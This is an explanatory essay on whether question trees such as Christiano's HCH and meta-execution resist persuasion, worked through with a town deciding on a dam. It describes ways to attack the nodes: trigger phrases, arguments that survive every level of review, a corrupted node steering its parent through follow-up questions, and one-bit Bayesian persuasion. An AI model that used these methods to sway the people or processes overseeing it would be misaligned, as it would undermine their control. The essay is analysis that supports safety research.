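# Do question trees with short answers guard against persuasion?

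## Question trees and the problem of the dominant speaker

A question tree is a way for a group to answer a hard question without meeting to discuss it. One person splits the question into smaller ones, gives each to someone else, and writes an answer from their short replies. Those people can split their own questions in the same way. Because nobody addresses the whole group, some people who work on AI safety hope that a persuasive speaker or a misleading argument has less influence in a tree than in an open discussion.

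Suppose two hundred residents of a town hold an open meeting to decide whether to build a dam. Early on, a fluent speaker describes the night of the last flood, with water in the school and a family on a roof. Everyone hears her at once, and the next six speakers answer her, for or against. By nine o'clock the meeting is about floods and whether the town looks after its people. At a quarter to ten, a surveyor mumbles through figures on the running costs, but half the hall has gone home. The fluent speaker need not have said anything false. The vote ends up close to her position partly because of what she knew and partly because she spoke early and well.

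In a question tree, one person receives a written question, such as whether a town should build a dam, and sends out three others: what would the dam cost, how much flood damage would it prevent, and what would the town lose upstream? Each goes to a different person in a separate room, who can consult the town archive but hasn't seen the other two questions. That person sends back a line or two. A fluent speaker, if she is in the tree at all, answers one of these questions, and only one person reads her answer, however well she words it.

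Each person in a question tree is a node. A node that asks a question is the parent of the node that answers it, and a node that splits a question into subquestions is a decomposer.

### HCH, the idealized case

Most of the argument concerns a version of the question tree that comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), he imagined a man called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano named the process HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

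In symbols, write H(q, M) for the answer Hugh gives to question q when he can consult machine M. HCH is then a machine for which

HCH(q) = H(q, HCH), for every question q.

Christiano offered this as the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", meaning roughly what a person would conclude with far more thinking than one life allows, though he said it has plenty of problems. Nobody can build the perfect machine, so he also described versions that replace it with something that could be built, such as an algorithm that predicts what Hugh would say after consulting the same algorithm. He left open whether those versions would still reflect Hugh's judgment.

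The definition is circular, and Richard Kennaway, a commenter on the post, asked how the process ever stops. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, then the copy does too. Another reader, Vaniver, gave the usual reply that Hugh answers whatever he can directly and divides only what is too complicated for him. In Vaniver's example, Hugh cannot prove a mathematical conjecture, but he could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for each separately. The copy who receives A finds that it would follow from Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy who receives Aa sees a proof straight away and writes it down.

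The dam question runs the same way. With invented figures, two levels of it might look like this:

| Node | Question | Answer sent back |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Should the town build the dam? | Not for flood protection alone. |
| A | What would the dam cost? | 9 million to build, 60,000 a year to run. |
| B | How much flood damage would it prevent? | About 120,000 a year. |
| Ba | How many floods has the town had in the last hundred years? | Nine. |
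| Bb | What did an average flood cost, in today's money? | About 2 million. |
| Bc | What share of that damage would a dam of this size have prevented? | About two thirds. |
| C | What would the town lose upstream? | Eleven farms and the upper road. |

Nodes A and C find their answers in the archive. Node B cannot, so it creates three subquestions. It then multiplies nine floods by 2 million by two thirds to get 12 million over a century, and reports 120,000 a year. The top node subtracts the running costs, calculates that the remaining 60,000 a year would take 150 years to repay the building work, and answers. It never receives the number of floods, and node Ba could do its whole job without any information about the proposed dam.

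Rafael Harth pointed out in another comment on the post that HCH is a family of trees, which differ in which person sits at every node and how long each copy has to think. Time also has to stop for a copy while it waits for its answers. Nobody knows how much such a tree could achieve. cousin_it suggested one day of thinking per person, ten questions each and ten levels, which comes to about 1.1 billion days of work. Christiano thought this was roughly enough to start without calculus and arrive at general relativity, at least if nodes could pass along pointers to material without reading it, and he admitted that most people were less hopeful. cousin_it objected that no copy has more than a day, which is not long enough to become fluent in calculus.

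The same reader noticed that more than one machine can satisfy the equation above. Suppose that reading a certain text would make Hugh write out the same text as his own answer. If Hugh always consulted the machine, a machine that returned this text to every question would fit the definition. Christiano agreed that where the chain of questions has no proper end, the definition picks out only a class of solutions, and someone has to rule out the bad ones. Kennaway's suggestion that each subquestion be smaller than the one above it helps, because the chain then ends with copies who consult nobody. The text can then get into the tree only if one of the copies comes up with it or someone outside sends it in.

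### Why a tree might be a guard

Christiano's post concerns one person's judgment and doesn't discuss meetings or fluent speakers. The hope for a guard against persuasion comes in when people ask whose judgment to idealize. The town could pick one trusted resident and ask what that person would conclude with unlimited help. Or it could try to pool the judgment of many residents. The obvious way to do that is to let them talk to each other, which can go wrong in two ways.

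Rhetorical dominance is having more influence on a group's conclusion than one's evidence justifies. It can come from fluency, status, confidence or speaking first. The woman with the flood story had some evidence, so she deserved some influence. The problem was that she had more influence than her evidence justified.

Group polarization can happen without a gifted speaker. It is the tendency of a deliberating group to move to a more extreme position in the direction its members already leaned. Psychologists had described the pattern before the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied it to law and political theory in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999). He gave two main causes. People adjust to what they see others do and think, and the arguments available in a group that leans one way mostly favour that side. In one of his examples, the punitive damages that jurors favour before deliberating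 have a median of $1 million and a mean of $1.5 million. He expected the jury's final award to exceed the median and perhaps the mean.

Neither effect is inevitable. Sunstein noted that groups in James Fishkin's deliberative polls, where the organisers supply material on each issue, do not systematically polarize. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues, including Fishkin, likewise found no routine or strong polarization in such polls, or movement towards the views of the socially advantaged participants. So a tree that does better than the dam meeting may still do no better than a well-run discussion.

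Still, a tree looks promising. A speaker needs an audience to dominate, and each answer in a tree goes to only one parent. Other people's opinions can sway only those who see them, and a node in one branch does not see the answers in the others. It is harder to correct for a set of arguments that mostly favors one side. A parent can ask for the missing side ("what would the town lose upstream?"), but only if it thinks to ask.

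Christiano described the general tradeoff as "the more guarded the human, the less capable the system". A Hugh who refuses to read anything risky will be hard to mislead, but he will also be of limited use on a question where the relevant evidence is long, technical or written by people with an interest in the outcome, as most documents about most dams are.

Who the nodes are also matters a good deal. In a single-person tree, every node is a copy of the same person, as in HCH. In a mixed tree, the nodes are different people, or models of different people. A single-person tree that answered the dam question would give the town Hugh's considered verdict. Neither the fluent speaker nor any other resident would take part. A mixed tree brings the residents back, along with their knowledge and whatever they want from the decision.

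Trees made of real people are nearly always mixed, for practical reasons. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a survey of designs from Ought, a research group that worked on building large pieces of thinking out of small ones, starts from a worker who has 15 minutes and treats HCH as the case with no limit on the number of calls to such workers. Nobody can pause a worker mid-thought and resume the same worker several times, so Ought prefers to have one worker ask a subquestion and a different worker continue when the answer arrives, with only the written notes to connect them.

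### Where the persuasion comes from

"Persuasion" covers at least three different troubles in a tree, and an argument that deals with one of them may not touch the others.

Even if every node in the tree is honest, persuasive text can enter from outside whenever a node reads something that no node wrote. For example, node Bc might search the town archive for the share of flood damage a dam would prevent, and open a glossy report that the building firm paid for. The original question might also come with a pamphlet attached.

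A node can also stop working honestly for the node that asked it. A message, or a sequence of messages, that causes this is an attack. Suppose the report not only gives Bc a wrong number but also convinces it that the dam is a moral necessity and that the nodes above are too timid to see it. Bc then chooses its answers for their effect on its parent. The original text may be far too long to send upwards, but Bc can write new text, and it knows what its parent asked. In a single-person tree, Bc also knows how its parent thinks, since the parent is the same person.

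Some participants have an agenda from the start. For example, the owner of the quarry that would supply the stone might sit at node A and estimate the cost. His agenda did not come from anything he read in the tree, so a filter on incoming text would not catch him. Only a mixed tree has this problem from the outset. Hugh may have his own bias about dams, which every copy will share, but no copy begins with a purpose to hide from the others. In a tree of Hugh's copies, the town protects itself by choosing the right person to copy.

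Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for the hope of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. This hope mainly concerns outside text and the nodes it persuades, but worries about the fluent speaker at the meeting are often about someone with an agenda.

### Four features that come apart

A question tree combines at least four features: a hierarchy, isolation of the nodes, short messages, and division of the question. A town could adopt any of these without the rest, but people who praise or criticise question trees tend to talk about the structure as one thing.

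Most towns already use a hierarchy alone. A committee discusses the dam freely and reports to the council, which decides. This limits who can speak to the people at the top, but it also concentrates responsibility there. Ought warns that in recursive schemes, if the person at the top makes a bad mistake, the overall answer is wrong, however good the work below.

Isolation means that a node sees only its own question and the replies to its own subquestions. The town could isolate its residents and keep the question whole by posting each resident the full file and collecting written opinions. Ought describes another arrangement of this kind, a chain in which each worker gets the entire problem plus the previous worker's notes, improves the partial answer and passes it on. Isolation stops residents from following one another. But even when each node acts sensibly on what it can see, some failures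 show up only in the whole, which no node sees. Isolation also wastes work. Vaniver remarked that a tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches.

Keeping messages short does not require a question tree. The chair of the dam meeting could have given every speaker thirty seconds. That would have shortened both the flood story and the surveyor's account, and the surveyor's figures make sense only with an explanation of what they leave out. Christiano's definition of HCH does not limit the length of a question or an answer. People add that limit in the hope of making the tree safer.

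Dividing the question is also a separate matter. The meeting could take cost, floods and upstream losses as three agenda items, with everybody in the room for all of them. Narrow questions are often easier to answer and check than broad ones, but a division can leave something out. The table above has no line for drinking water or electricity, and if the dam would supply either, the top node's "no" may be wrong even though every answer it received was right. Framing power is the influence that comes from choosing the subquestions, their wording and order, and how the answers combine. HCH does not require Hugh to divide the question. He can answer the dam question directly, but then the tree adds nothing to his unaided judgment.

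Actual designs combine these features to different degrees. Ought's survey includes follow-up messages, which let a parent question a node further, and a command that lays out the whole tree of questions and answers so that other nodes can examine it. Both reduce isolation somewhat to improve the chance of catching mistakes. So when someone claims that "the tree" protects against persuasion, or fails to, it helps to ask which of the four features is meant to provide the protection, and against which source.

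Some people think a persuasive argument needs length, so a question tree with short enough answers will keep most such arguments out. Others reply that a few well-chosen words can still persuade a reader, and that the effects of short messages add up over many exchanges. A third group objects that the tree only shifts power from the best speaker to whoever divides the question. A fourth accepts that a tree may block bad arguments but expects it to lose too much good reasoning as well.

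## The view that small pieces keep persuasive arguments out

Christiano has given the fullest argument that a question tree can resist persuasion. He begins with two ways in which a copy of him might turn against the group. He first supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If three copies answer every question and the majority wins, the urge does harm only when at least two of them feel it on the same day. That happens on about three days in a trillion if the copies fail independently. Christiano calls this use of extra copies reliability amplification.

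If a clever argument for sabotaging the group convinces one copy, it will also convince the other nine who read it, because all ten are the same person. Asking more copies only adds votes for sabotage. Security amplification therefore needs another method, and Christiano suggests that no copy should ever read the whole argument.

### Keeping every question below the danger level

Suppose every question has a measurable complexity. Let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person, and let k₀ be the complexity at which questions become too simple to divide further. Christiano hopes that kₐ is greater than k₀.

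Suppose, with invented numbers, that kₐ is 40 and k₀ is 25. A question of complexity 60 contains a hidden attack that might fool a single person who read it. The group instead divides the question into pieces with a complexity below 40, which are all safe to read because no attack is that simple. But if kₐ were 20, some of the questions that nobody can divide could themselves be attacks, so splitting would not protect the group.

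If the method works once, a whole group can serve as a single member of a larger group, which should be even harder to attack. Groups of groups soon cost too much to run, so Christiano would train an AI system to imitate the group cheaply and build the next group from copies of that system. He wants each round to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack, because adding a fixed amount each time would take far too many rounds. The method can only remove weaknesses that came from the original person, so any weaknesses that training introduces need other remedies.

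Christiano listed five things that someone would have to supply:

- a procedure for dividing questions;
- a suitable measure of complexity;
- an argument that the procedure divides every question above k₀ into strictly simpler ones;
- an argument that every question below k₀ is safe;
- an argument that the group is corrigible if all its members are, meaning that it is honest and helpful to the person it serves and leaves that person in control.

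He proposed candidates for the procedure and the measure and gave partial arguments for the rest. He considered the group's corrigibility an important open problem, since innocent steps can add up to a harmful whole. The list also depends on the members being honest at the start, so it doesn't protect against someone like the quarry owner.

### Measuring the complexity of a question

Christiano's measure starts from what he would do if someone asked him to pick a question at random. He might type random characters, or ask about something that happened to him. Half of the time, he would make up a question, imagine answering it, and pick one of the subquestions that came up. He excludes any method that sets out to do harm. Write µ(Q) for the probability that he ends up with question Q. Its complexity is then

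k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits. A question that he would pick once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits, and one he would pick once in a million tries has about 20. "Complex" here means unlikely, whatever the question's length. An argument tuned to break one particular reader should be very unlikely, because finding it takes a lot of searching.

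The measure also applies to a source that sends many questions. If η(Q) is the probability that the source sends Q, the source's complexity is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all questions. This is roughly the number of bits of selection it takes to get from Christiano's random questions to the source's questions.

A subquestion can be simpler than its parent because many parents may lead to it. In Christiano's example, "when did [a] happen?" might come up when someone wants to know whether [a] helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Each of these is another route by which he could arrive at the same subquestion, so their probabilities add up. Suppose that the possible parents of subquestion Q′ are Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and that each has N subquestions. He uses the subquestion method half of the time and then picks one of the N, which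 gives

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

Q′ is simpler than its actual parent Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The formula guarantees this when Q accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total in the brackets. With 16 subquestions per question, 2N is 32, so the guarantee requires that someone who sees only the subquestion has less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the parent. Each subquestion therefore has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent (32 is 2 to the power of 5). Four of those bits make up for the choice among 16 subquestions, and the fifth makes up for the half of the time that Christiano spends on other methods.

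In the dam tree, "How many floods has the town had in the last hundred years?" could come from questions about insurance, the site of a new school or the history of the valley. If it had 1,024 equally likely parents, it would be at least 32 times as likely as any one of them, so at least 5 bits simpler. "What share of that damage would a dam of this size have prevented?" reveals much more about its parent. If only eight equally likely questions led to it, the formula would guarantee it only a quarter of its parent's probability, so it could be 2 bits more complex than its parent. It might still be simpler, because Christiano could also arrive at it by another method, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

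So the guarantee favours subquestions that reveal little about their purpose, but many useful subquestions reveal more. The definition also doesn't exclude common questions that are harmful. If an everyday question reliably upset Hugh, it would count as simple and still be an attack.

Christiano had no faith in the details, writing that "there's no way that this is the right definition to use", but he expected that people could find a better one. He thought the links from subquestions to questions should form a small set expander. This roughly means that any small collection of subquestions connects to a much larger collection of possible parent questions, so the subquestions cannot all point back to the same few questions.

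### Meta-execution on one sentence

If the top node reads a misleading pamphlet to decide how to divide it, the node may be misled before the work is split up. Meta-execution is Christiano's procedure for avoiding this. Each node receives a short message in which anything long appears only as a pointer, such as [1]. The node can open a pointer, create another node, send a message to a node and read the reply, or send its answer to its parent and stop.

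Suppose that the building firm's report contains the sentence "The dam is a moral necessity". Christiano sketched the procedure for a longer sentence about unruly schoolchildren. For this one it would go roughly as follows:

1. The top node receives the message "What is the meaning of the sentence with word list [1]?" It does not open [1].
2. It learns that the list has six words, so there are five places to cut it in two. For one of these cuts, [2] points to "The dam" and [3] points to "is a moral necessity".
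3. It asks one node for the likely meanings of [2] and another for the likely meanings of [3], with an estimate of how plausible each meaning is. Those nodes cut their own lists in the same way, until some node opens a list with a single word in it.
4. The node that opens "dam" replies with pointers to two meanings, a barrier across a river and the mother of a foal.
5. For each pair of meanings that comes back, the parent asks what the joined phrase could mean and how plausible that is. The foal's mother drops out here, because few people would describe a mare as a moral necessity.
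6. The top node receives something like "the claim that [4] has property [5]". It asks whether [5] is a matter of fact or of what people ought to do, learns that it is about what people ought to do, and records the sentence as the firm's opinion.

No node has processed the sentence. The system can even produce its final answer this way, by splitting the task into questions about the first character and the rest, until only yes-or-no questions remain.

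The obvious drawback is that reading a long report takes many nodes. Christiano replies that no single group has to do all of the work. If each member of a group is already a group that divides sentences into words, the larger group can handle a thousand-word message just by dividing it into sentences.

Any benefit comes from who writes the messages. The firm wrote the report, but the nodes write almost everything that other nodes read about it, and they try not to mislead readers like themselves. An attacker has to get past that effort as well. Christiano thought it would be hard to tell whether this made a group more secure, even if meta-execution worked.

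### Three kinds of attack

He tried the procedure on three imagined weaknesses. He admitted he could not argue convincingly that it would deal with any of them, and aimed only to show why it might.

In the simplest case, a node fails whenever it encounters a magic phrase. Suppose the phrase is "not playing solitaire", even thinking of it causes the failure, and nobody knows about the problem, so nobody knows to filter it out. Under meta-execution, one node reads "not", another reads "playing" and another reads "solitaire", while the nodes above them handle only pointers to meanings. A node might still come up with the phrase while working on those meanings. To make this less likely, nodes can vary their wording at random so that an attacker cannot predict what they will write. Instead of simply sending the phrase, the attacker has to create a situation in which the nodes will probably produce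 it themselves.

In a big enough tree, the trigger phrase will still occasionally turn up by accident. Extra copies can help, because the accident affects only a few of them. But the defense depends on the phrase being rare. If the trigger were "one more", Christiano would give up. Meta-execution looks most useful against a rare trigger phrase, but this is also the case that least resembles persuasion, because the phrase causes harm without giving anyone a reason for anything.

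An unreasonably compelling argument gives reasons, but it convinces people whether or not its conclusion is true. Christiano was thinking of arguments from intelligences more powerful than humans, which might be able to convince a person of almost anything. Handling the words separately doesn't protect against such arguments, because eventually someone has to judge the argument. He therefore proposed dividing the judging too. A node might be asked "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" and have to work out how to check this without opening everything in the brackets.

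He considers a judgment good if the person would endorse it after seeing how they reached it. So a node reviews an outline of its own reasoning ("I concluded [x] from [a] and [b]") and judges whether it was right to be convinced. If the outline looks sound but the argument is still misleading, one of the steps may be misleading, and other nodes can divide that step further. Or the node may have misjudged the outline, in which case it can review an outline of how it made that judgment, and repeat the process.

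An attacker would then need an argument that remains convincing at every level, which Christiano called a fixed point. If one exists, adding rounds cannot make an attack harder than finding that argument. But he found it very hard to think of a plausible example that was plainly wrong. He thought that passing every level strongly suggested that an argument was "convincing for endorsed reasons".

A common mistake about probability seems to be an example. The town has had nine floods in a hundred years, or about one every eleven years. Suppose the last was twenty years ago, and the firm's report argues that another is overdue. If floods happen independently of each other, a long gap does not make the next one more likely, but Hugh believes it does, so the copy that judges this step accepts it. The copy that sees the outline reads that someone expected an event soon because it happens every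 so often and hasn't happened for a while, which seems reasonable to Hugh. A copy that has to decide whether such reasoning is generally reliable also says yes, so the mistaken argument passes every level.

The procedure therefore tests whether an argument fits the standards that a person already has. This still gives some protection, because the fluent speaker at the meeting could not win through her delivery and would need to find a mistake that Hugh would defend on reflection. A more capable opponent would look for such mistakes. It could also use only true premises and sound steps but leave out the farms upstream, and checking the steps that are present would not reveal the omission. Christiano's claim is therefore right if "good reasons" means reasons that the person would endorse, but not if it means reasons that make the conclusion likely to be true. He did accept that a plainly wrong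 argument could conceivably pass every level.

He was more worried that meta-execution might not be able to evaluate arguments at all, so that nodes would have to go back to judging them directly. He thought people could test this by acting as the nodes themselves. He had already spent part of a summer trying meta-execution in a programming project. This made him more optimistic about it, though he was unsure whether it was a practical way to write programs.

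Christiano's remaining case is an appeal to a broken intuition. A person may be able to answer some questions in twenty seconds without being able to say where the answers came from. Most of those answers may be fine, but some will be very unreliable. His example is someone who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and gives an irrational answer. An attacker could make an important decision depend on that question. The family on the roof had a similar effect at the dam meeting.

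A node cannot break an intuition like this into smaller parts, but the nodes around it can treat it more carefully. They can ask the same question with many details changed at random and compare the answers. For the dam, they might ask about a family on a roof in another town, a family whose farm the reservoir would cover, and a hundred families with flooded cellars. If only the original story produces a strong reaction, something about that story is probably responsible. The nodes can also look for reasons why intuition might be unreliable in this case, and count the reaction as one piece of evidence instead of letting it settle the matter.

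Christiano was not sure on what grounds anyone could call the reaction a vulnerability if it survives all of this. This answer has the same limits as before, because someone who always cares too little about the hundred cellars will do so in every version of the question. Christiano did not think it obvious that people "should rest comfortably" at this point.

### How small is small enough?

All of this works only if the smallest useful questions are safe. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same for numbers like 10³⁰ (about 27 and 100 bits on his measure of complexity). He did not know where between these numbers attacks would begin to appear. The reader he had in mind was a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who had heard about every danger that people could think of beforehand.

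William Saunders, another alignment researcher, treated the figures as the number of different inputs that a node might receive, and worked out roughly how much a node could then read:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any string of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
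| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Typical English allows more words because each word is partly predictable from the others, but ten words is still very little. "What would the town lose upstream?" fits. "What share of that damage would a dam of this size have prevented?" has thirteen words, so node Bc could not read its own question. It might receive "What share of [1] would [2] have prevented?" instead, and would then need help with both pointers. The three answers that reach the top node total nineteen words, which is already more than Christiano felt safe with if the limit applies to everything a node can see at once.

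Saunders called a node under a limit like this a "low-bandwidth overseer". Everything it reads, including the replies to its subquestions, must come from a small finite set, although it can pass on pointers to material it never opens. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, and can read as much as it likes in that time. The nodes in the dam tree and in most descriptions of HCH are high-bandwidth overseers. If one of them falls for an attack, it has plenty of room to pass the attack on, and a larger tree has more nodes that might be the first to fall for one.

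Saunders thought that people could easily become overconfident by confusing high-bandwidth trees with low-bandwidth ones. A high-bandwidth tree seems plausible because its nodes work much as people normally do. But as he understood Christiano, the low-bandwidth version was the most likely to stay secure. Its nodes lose abilities such as translating a whole sentence well, and could in principle be replaced by a lookup table.

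Saunders and others also discussed using a high-bandwidth tree only briefly, to design the rules that low-bandwidth nodes would follow. A tree with 10¹⁵ nodes might finish the design safely even if one with 10²⁰ would probably meet an attack. But a corrupted tree could hide the attack in its design, and the attack might then corrupt whoever checked the design.

Christiano suggested a way to test the lower figure. One person who writes a question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, so ten people produce 2 million. They could use methods that generate many questions at a time, and would only have to try out the ones that looked like possible attacks. He guessed that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. If so, a year of work by ten people would be equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion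 random questions, and they would cover the equivalent of 100 million in three weeks to five years. He would be surprised if they found an attack that worked on a careful person, but he thought that if they did, the person could probably be prepared better.

Even a search that found no attacks would show only that they are rare. If one random question in 10⁸ is an attack, cousin_it's tree of about 1.1 billion copies would still contain about eleven, assuming its questions are like random ones. Real attackers also would not choose their questions at random.

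A low-bandwidth tree allows a stronger test, because people can try every input on the list. At thirty seconds per input, a thousand people could get through 10⁸ inputs in about six months, but would need about 5 × 10²¹ years for 10³⁰ inputs. Even the search of 10⁸ inputs would miss any attack that needs several messages. Both of Christiano's numbers are intuitions, not measurements. He described how the search could work but reported no results from one.

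### What became of the idea

Christiano first published his three cases in October 2016. He later added a note saying that the basic approach to security amplification still seemed plausible, but that "it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He did not give a reason in the note.

The likeliest one comes from Christiano's discussions with Saunders and Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, about whether a tree could keep up with ordinary machine learning. A learning system can find a rule that predicts well even though nobody can explain why it works, and such a rule has no meaningful parts to divide among nodes. Christiano's example was a random circuit of 20 logic gates inside a black box, where an observer sees only the inputs and outputs and at some point can only guess and check. A competitive tree would need some trial and error of this kind. He considered that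 dangerous because a search for whatever works may find something that works and is also harmful. Meta-execution divides reasoning that people can already put into steps, and does not make such a search safe. This may be what he meant in the note, but that is an inference.

A critic raised a different problem when Christiano offered prizes for objections to his approach. Meta-execution can run any computer program, given the right instructions, and useful systems tend to acquire this ability whether or not their designers want it. Attackers already exploit it in ordinary software by stringing together fragments of code already on the machine. In the same way, the building firm could write its report so that the nodes, each doing one small and reasonable step, ended up running a calculation of the firm's choice, without the firm having to persuade any of them. Saunders added that small pieces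 could make this harder to notice, since no node sees enough of the input to become suspicious. Using small pieces might therefore make the tree as a whole less secure, even though each node is more secure.

Christiano later worked on a more general condition he called ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any simpler computation. The condition describes what a tree would have to achieve but does not repair meta-execution.

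Some years later, a reader searched LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, found only one passing mention of security amplification or meta-execution in the previous three years, and asked why people had stopped talking about them. One person replied that the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy would not necessarily behave well. As of October 2026, neither Christiano nor anyone else appears to have returned to the scheme under either name.

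## The view that short messages can still persuade

David Udell, who wrote about HCH as a graduate student in philosophy, thought that short messages would keep out most of the arguments that turn people against their old goals. Several book-length manifestos have converted large numbers of readers. Arguing for a whole worldview in the 280 characters of a tweet is much harder, though Udell was not confident that nobody could do it. He asked readers how long the last argument that changed their minds about what matters was. He also expected a length limit to keep such arguments from spreading, since a node converted by a manifesto could not send the whole manifesto to its parent.

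A commenter on his post replied that the first 280 characters only have to prompt the parent to ask a question whose answer continues the conversion. The commenter agreed that converting someone in such small pieces would be difficult, but found it "much less clear that it's implausible".

In the dam tree, suppose the building firm's report has convinced node Bc that the town faces ruin. Its parent, B, asks what share of the flood damage a dam would have prevented. Bc replies, "Two thirds, until the old bridge goes." B had not planned to ask about the bridge, but now it does. The copy that receives this question finds the firm's chapter on bridges and reports that a collapse would cut off the hospital, so B asks about the hospital. None of these messages would persuade anyone by itself, and B requested all of them.

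Bc cannot direct the process after it has answered, because new copies receive the later questions. But in a single-person tree, those copies are of the same person, so a chapter that convinced Bc will probably convince them too. In a mixed tree, the question about the bridge is more likely to reach someone the chapter does not convince.

### A limit on each message or on each reader

Suppose a tree applies Christiano's safer figure to each message, so that every answer comes from a list of 10⁸. A parent that reads four answers can then receive

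10⁸ × 10⁸ × 10⁸ × 10⁸ = 10³²

different combinations, a hundred times the 10³⁰ that Christiano considered fairly unsafe. Adding the parent's own question, from a list of the same size, brings the total to 10⁴⁰.

Limits in words behave the same way. Saunders estimated that 10⁸ inputs correspond to ten words of typical English, which implies that each extra word multiplies the number of likely messages by about six. Udell favoured a limit of about six common words, which he thought Christiano considered sure to be safe. The totals below are rough.

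| Limit on each answer | Answers read | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| A list of 10⁸ messages | 4 | 10³² |
| Six words | 4 | 10¹⁹ |
| Six words | 7 | 10³³ |
| 280 characters | 1 | 10³⁹ |

A single tweet therefore exceeds the unsafe figure. If a parent asks four subquestions and each answer is six words long, the answers together fall in the range where Christiano did not know what to expect. Seven such answers exceed that range.

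These totals overstate the danger when honest nodes answer separately. Nobody chooses the combination of answers, so a harmful one can arise only by chance, and a single corrupted node would control only its own answer. The larger numbers matter when something influences several answers at once. For example, all four child nodes might read the same pamphlet, or each answer might shape the next question, as with the bridge.

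The natural reply to the commenter's objection is to limit the total that a node reads, as Saunders's definition of a low-bandwidth overseer already does. The objection therefore applies to trees that limit only the separate messages. But a limit on the total leaves little room for each message. If four answers have to share 10⁸ possibilities, each can take only 100 values, and if the question counts too, each of the five messages can take about 40, which is about two words of ordinary English. Node A could report that the dam would cost "9 million", but not that it would also cost 60,000 a year to run.

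Another way to limit how much each worker reads is to replace workers more often, as in Ought's preferred arrangement. But the notes workers pass on still carry the effects of earlier messages. If the first worker writes "check the bridge", the second will check the bridge without having seen the answer that raised the subject.

### One word can be enough

Everything so far assumes that a persuader needs words. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed how much a person can influence a rational listener just by choosing what information the listener gets. In their main example, a prosecutor tries to get a judge to convict, and the same numbers work for the dam.

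Suppose that 30% of proposed dams are worth building, and that a town approves a dam if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the dam is worth building. The town always refuses if it learns nothing more, and approves 30% of the time if it learns the truth. The building firm wants every dam approved, and it may choose a test whose result the town will see as "yes" or "no".

The firm's best test says "yes" to every good dam and to some of the bad ones. Let q be the probability that a bad dam passes. After a "yes", the chance that the dam is good is

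0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This must be at least 0.5, so q can be as high as 3/7. The probability of a "yes", and so of the firm winning approval, is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

In a thousand towns, 300 dams would be worth building and 700 would not. The test passes all 300 good dams and 300 of the bad ones. A town that sees a "yes" knows its dam has only an even chance of being good, but that is just enough for the town to approve it. The 300 good decisions to build and the 300 bad ones cancel out, so the towns are no better off on average than if they had refused every dam without seeing the test.

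The firm needs only one bit to have all of this influence. The town can only approve or refuse, so the firm could replace any longer report with a recommendation of the decision that report would lead to. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved more generally that a persuader never needs more messages than the listener has options. Cutting the firm's report from a book to a single word would therefore not reduce the firm's influence.

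The firm does not have to lie either. It might test the dam against a selection of past floods that every good dam and three in seven bad dams would have controlled. Node Bc looks up the result and truthfully reports, "Passed."

### What the town has to know

The calculation assumes that the town knows the firm's rule for reporting and that the firm cannot change the rule after seeing the result. A public testing standard might work this way. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied the opposite case in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), where an informed person sees the facts first and then says whatever suits them. The listener understands this and discounts the message.

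If the firm wants approval whatever the facts are, it will say "yes" about every dam. The town then learns nothing from a "yes", still puts the chance at 30%, and refuses, so the firm's success rate drops from 60% to zero.

Some information can get through if the two sides partly agree. Suppose the right height for a dam could be anything from 0 to 100 feet, all equally likely, and an engineer who knows the right height always wants 10 feet more. If the town believed exact figures, the engineer would add 10 feet to every one. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the most informative report the town can trust is whether the right height is above or below 30 feet. The town responds with 65 feet or 15 feet, the middle of each range. An engineer whose dam should be exactly 30 feet high wants 40, which is halfway between the town's two responses, and so has no reason to prefer either report. One bit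 is again enough, and more words would not help, because the conflict of interest limits how much the town can believe.

These results assume that the listener correctly allows for the speaker's motives. A node in a single-person tree has good reason to be less suspicious, since it expects its copies to be honest. If Bc passes on the firm's "yes" as though it came from a neutral test, B may believe it. The firm could then say "yes" about every dam and win every time, so the 60% is not an upper limit on how often the firm can win with a one-word answer in a real tree.

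A suspicious parent can also learn from what a report leaves out. If B knows that the firm has figures for every decade but hears about only two decades, it can assume that the other figures look bad. A strict length limit makes this inference harder, because an honest node would also have to leave out most of the figures.

### Persuasion through narrow channels

In *Persuasion with Limited Communication Capacity*, Maël Le Treust and Tristan Tomala (2019) considered a persuader with only a few possible messages, some of which may arrive garbled. They worked out the most such a persuader can achieve given the number of bits the channel can carry reliably. The persuader can get as close as desired to this maximum by handling many similar, independent decisions together.

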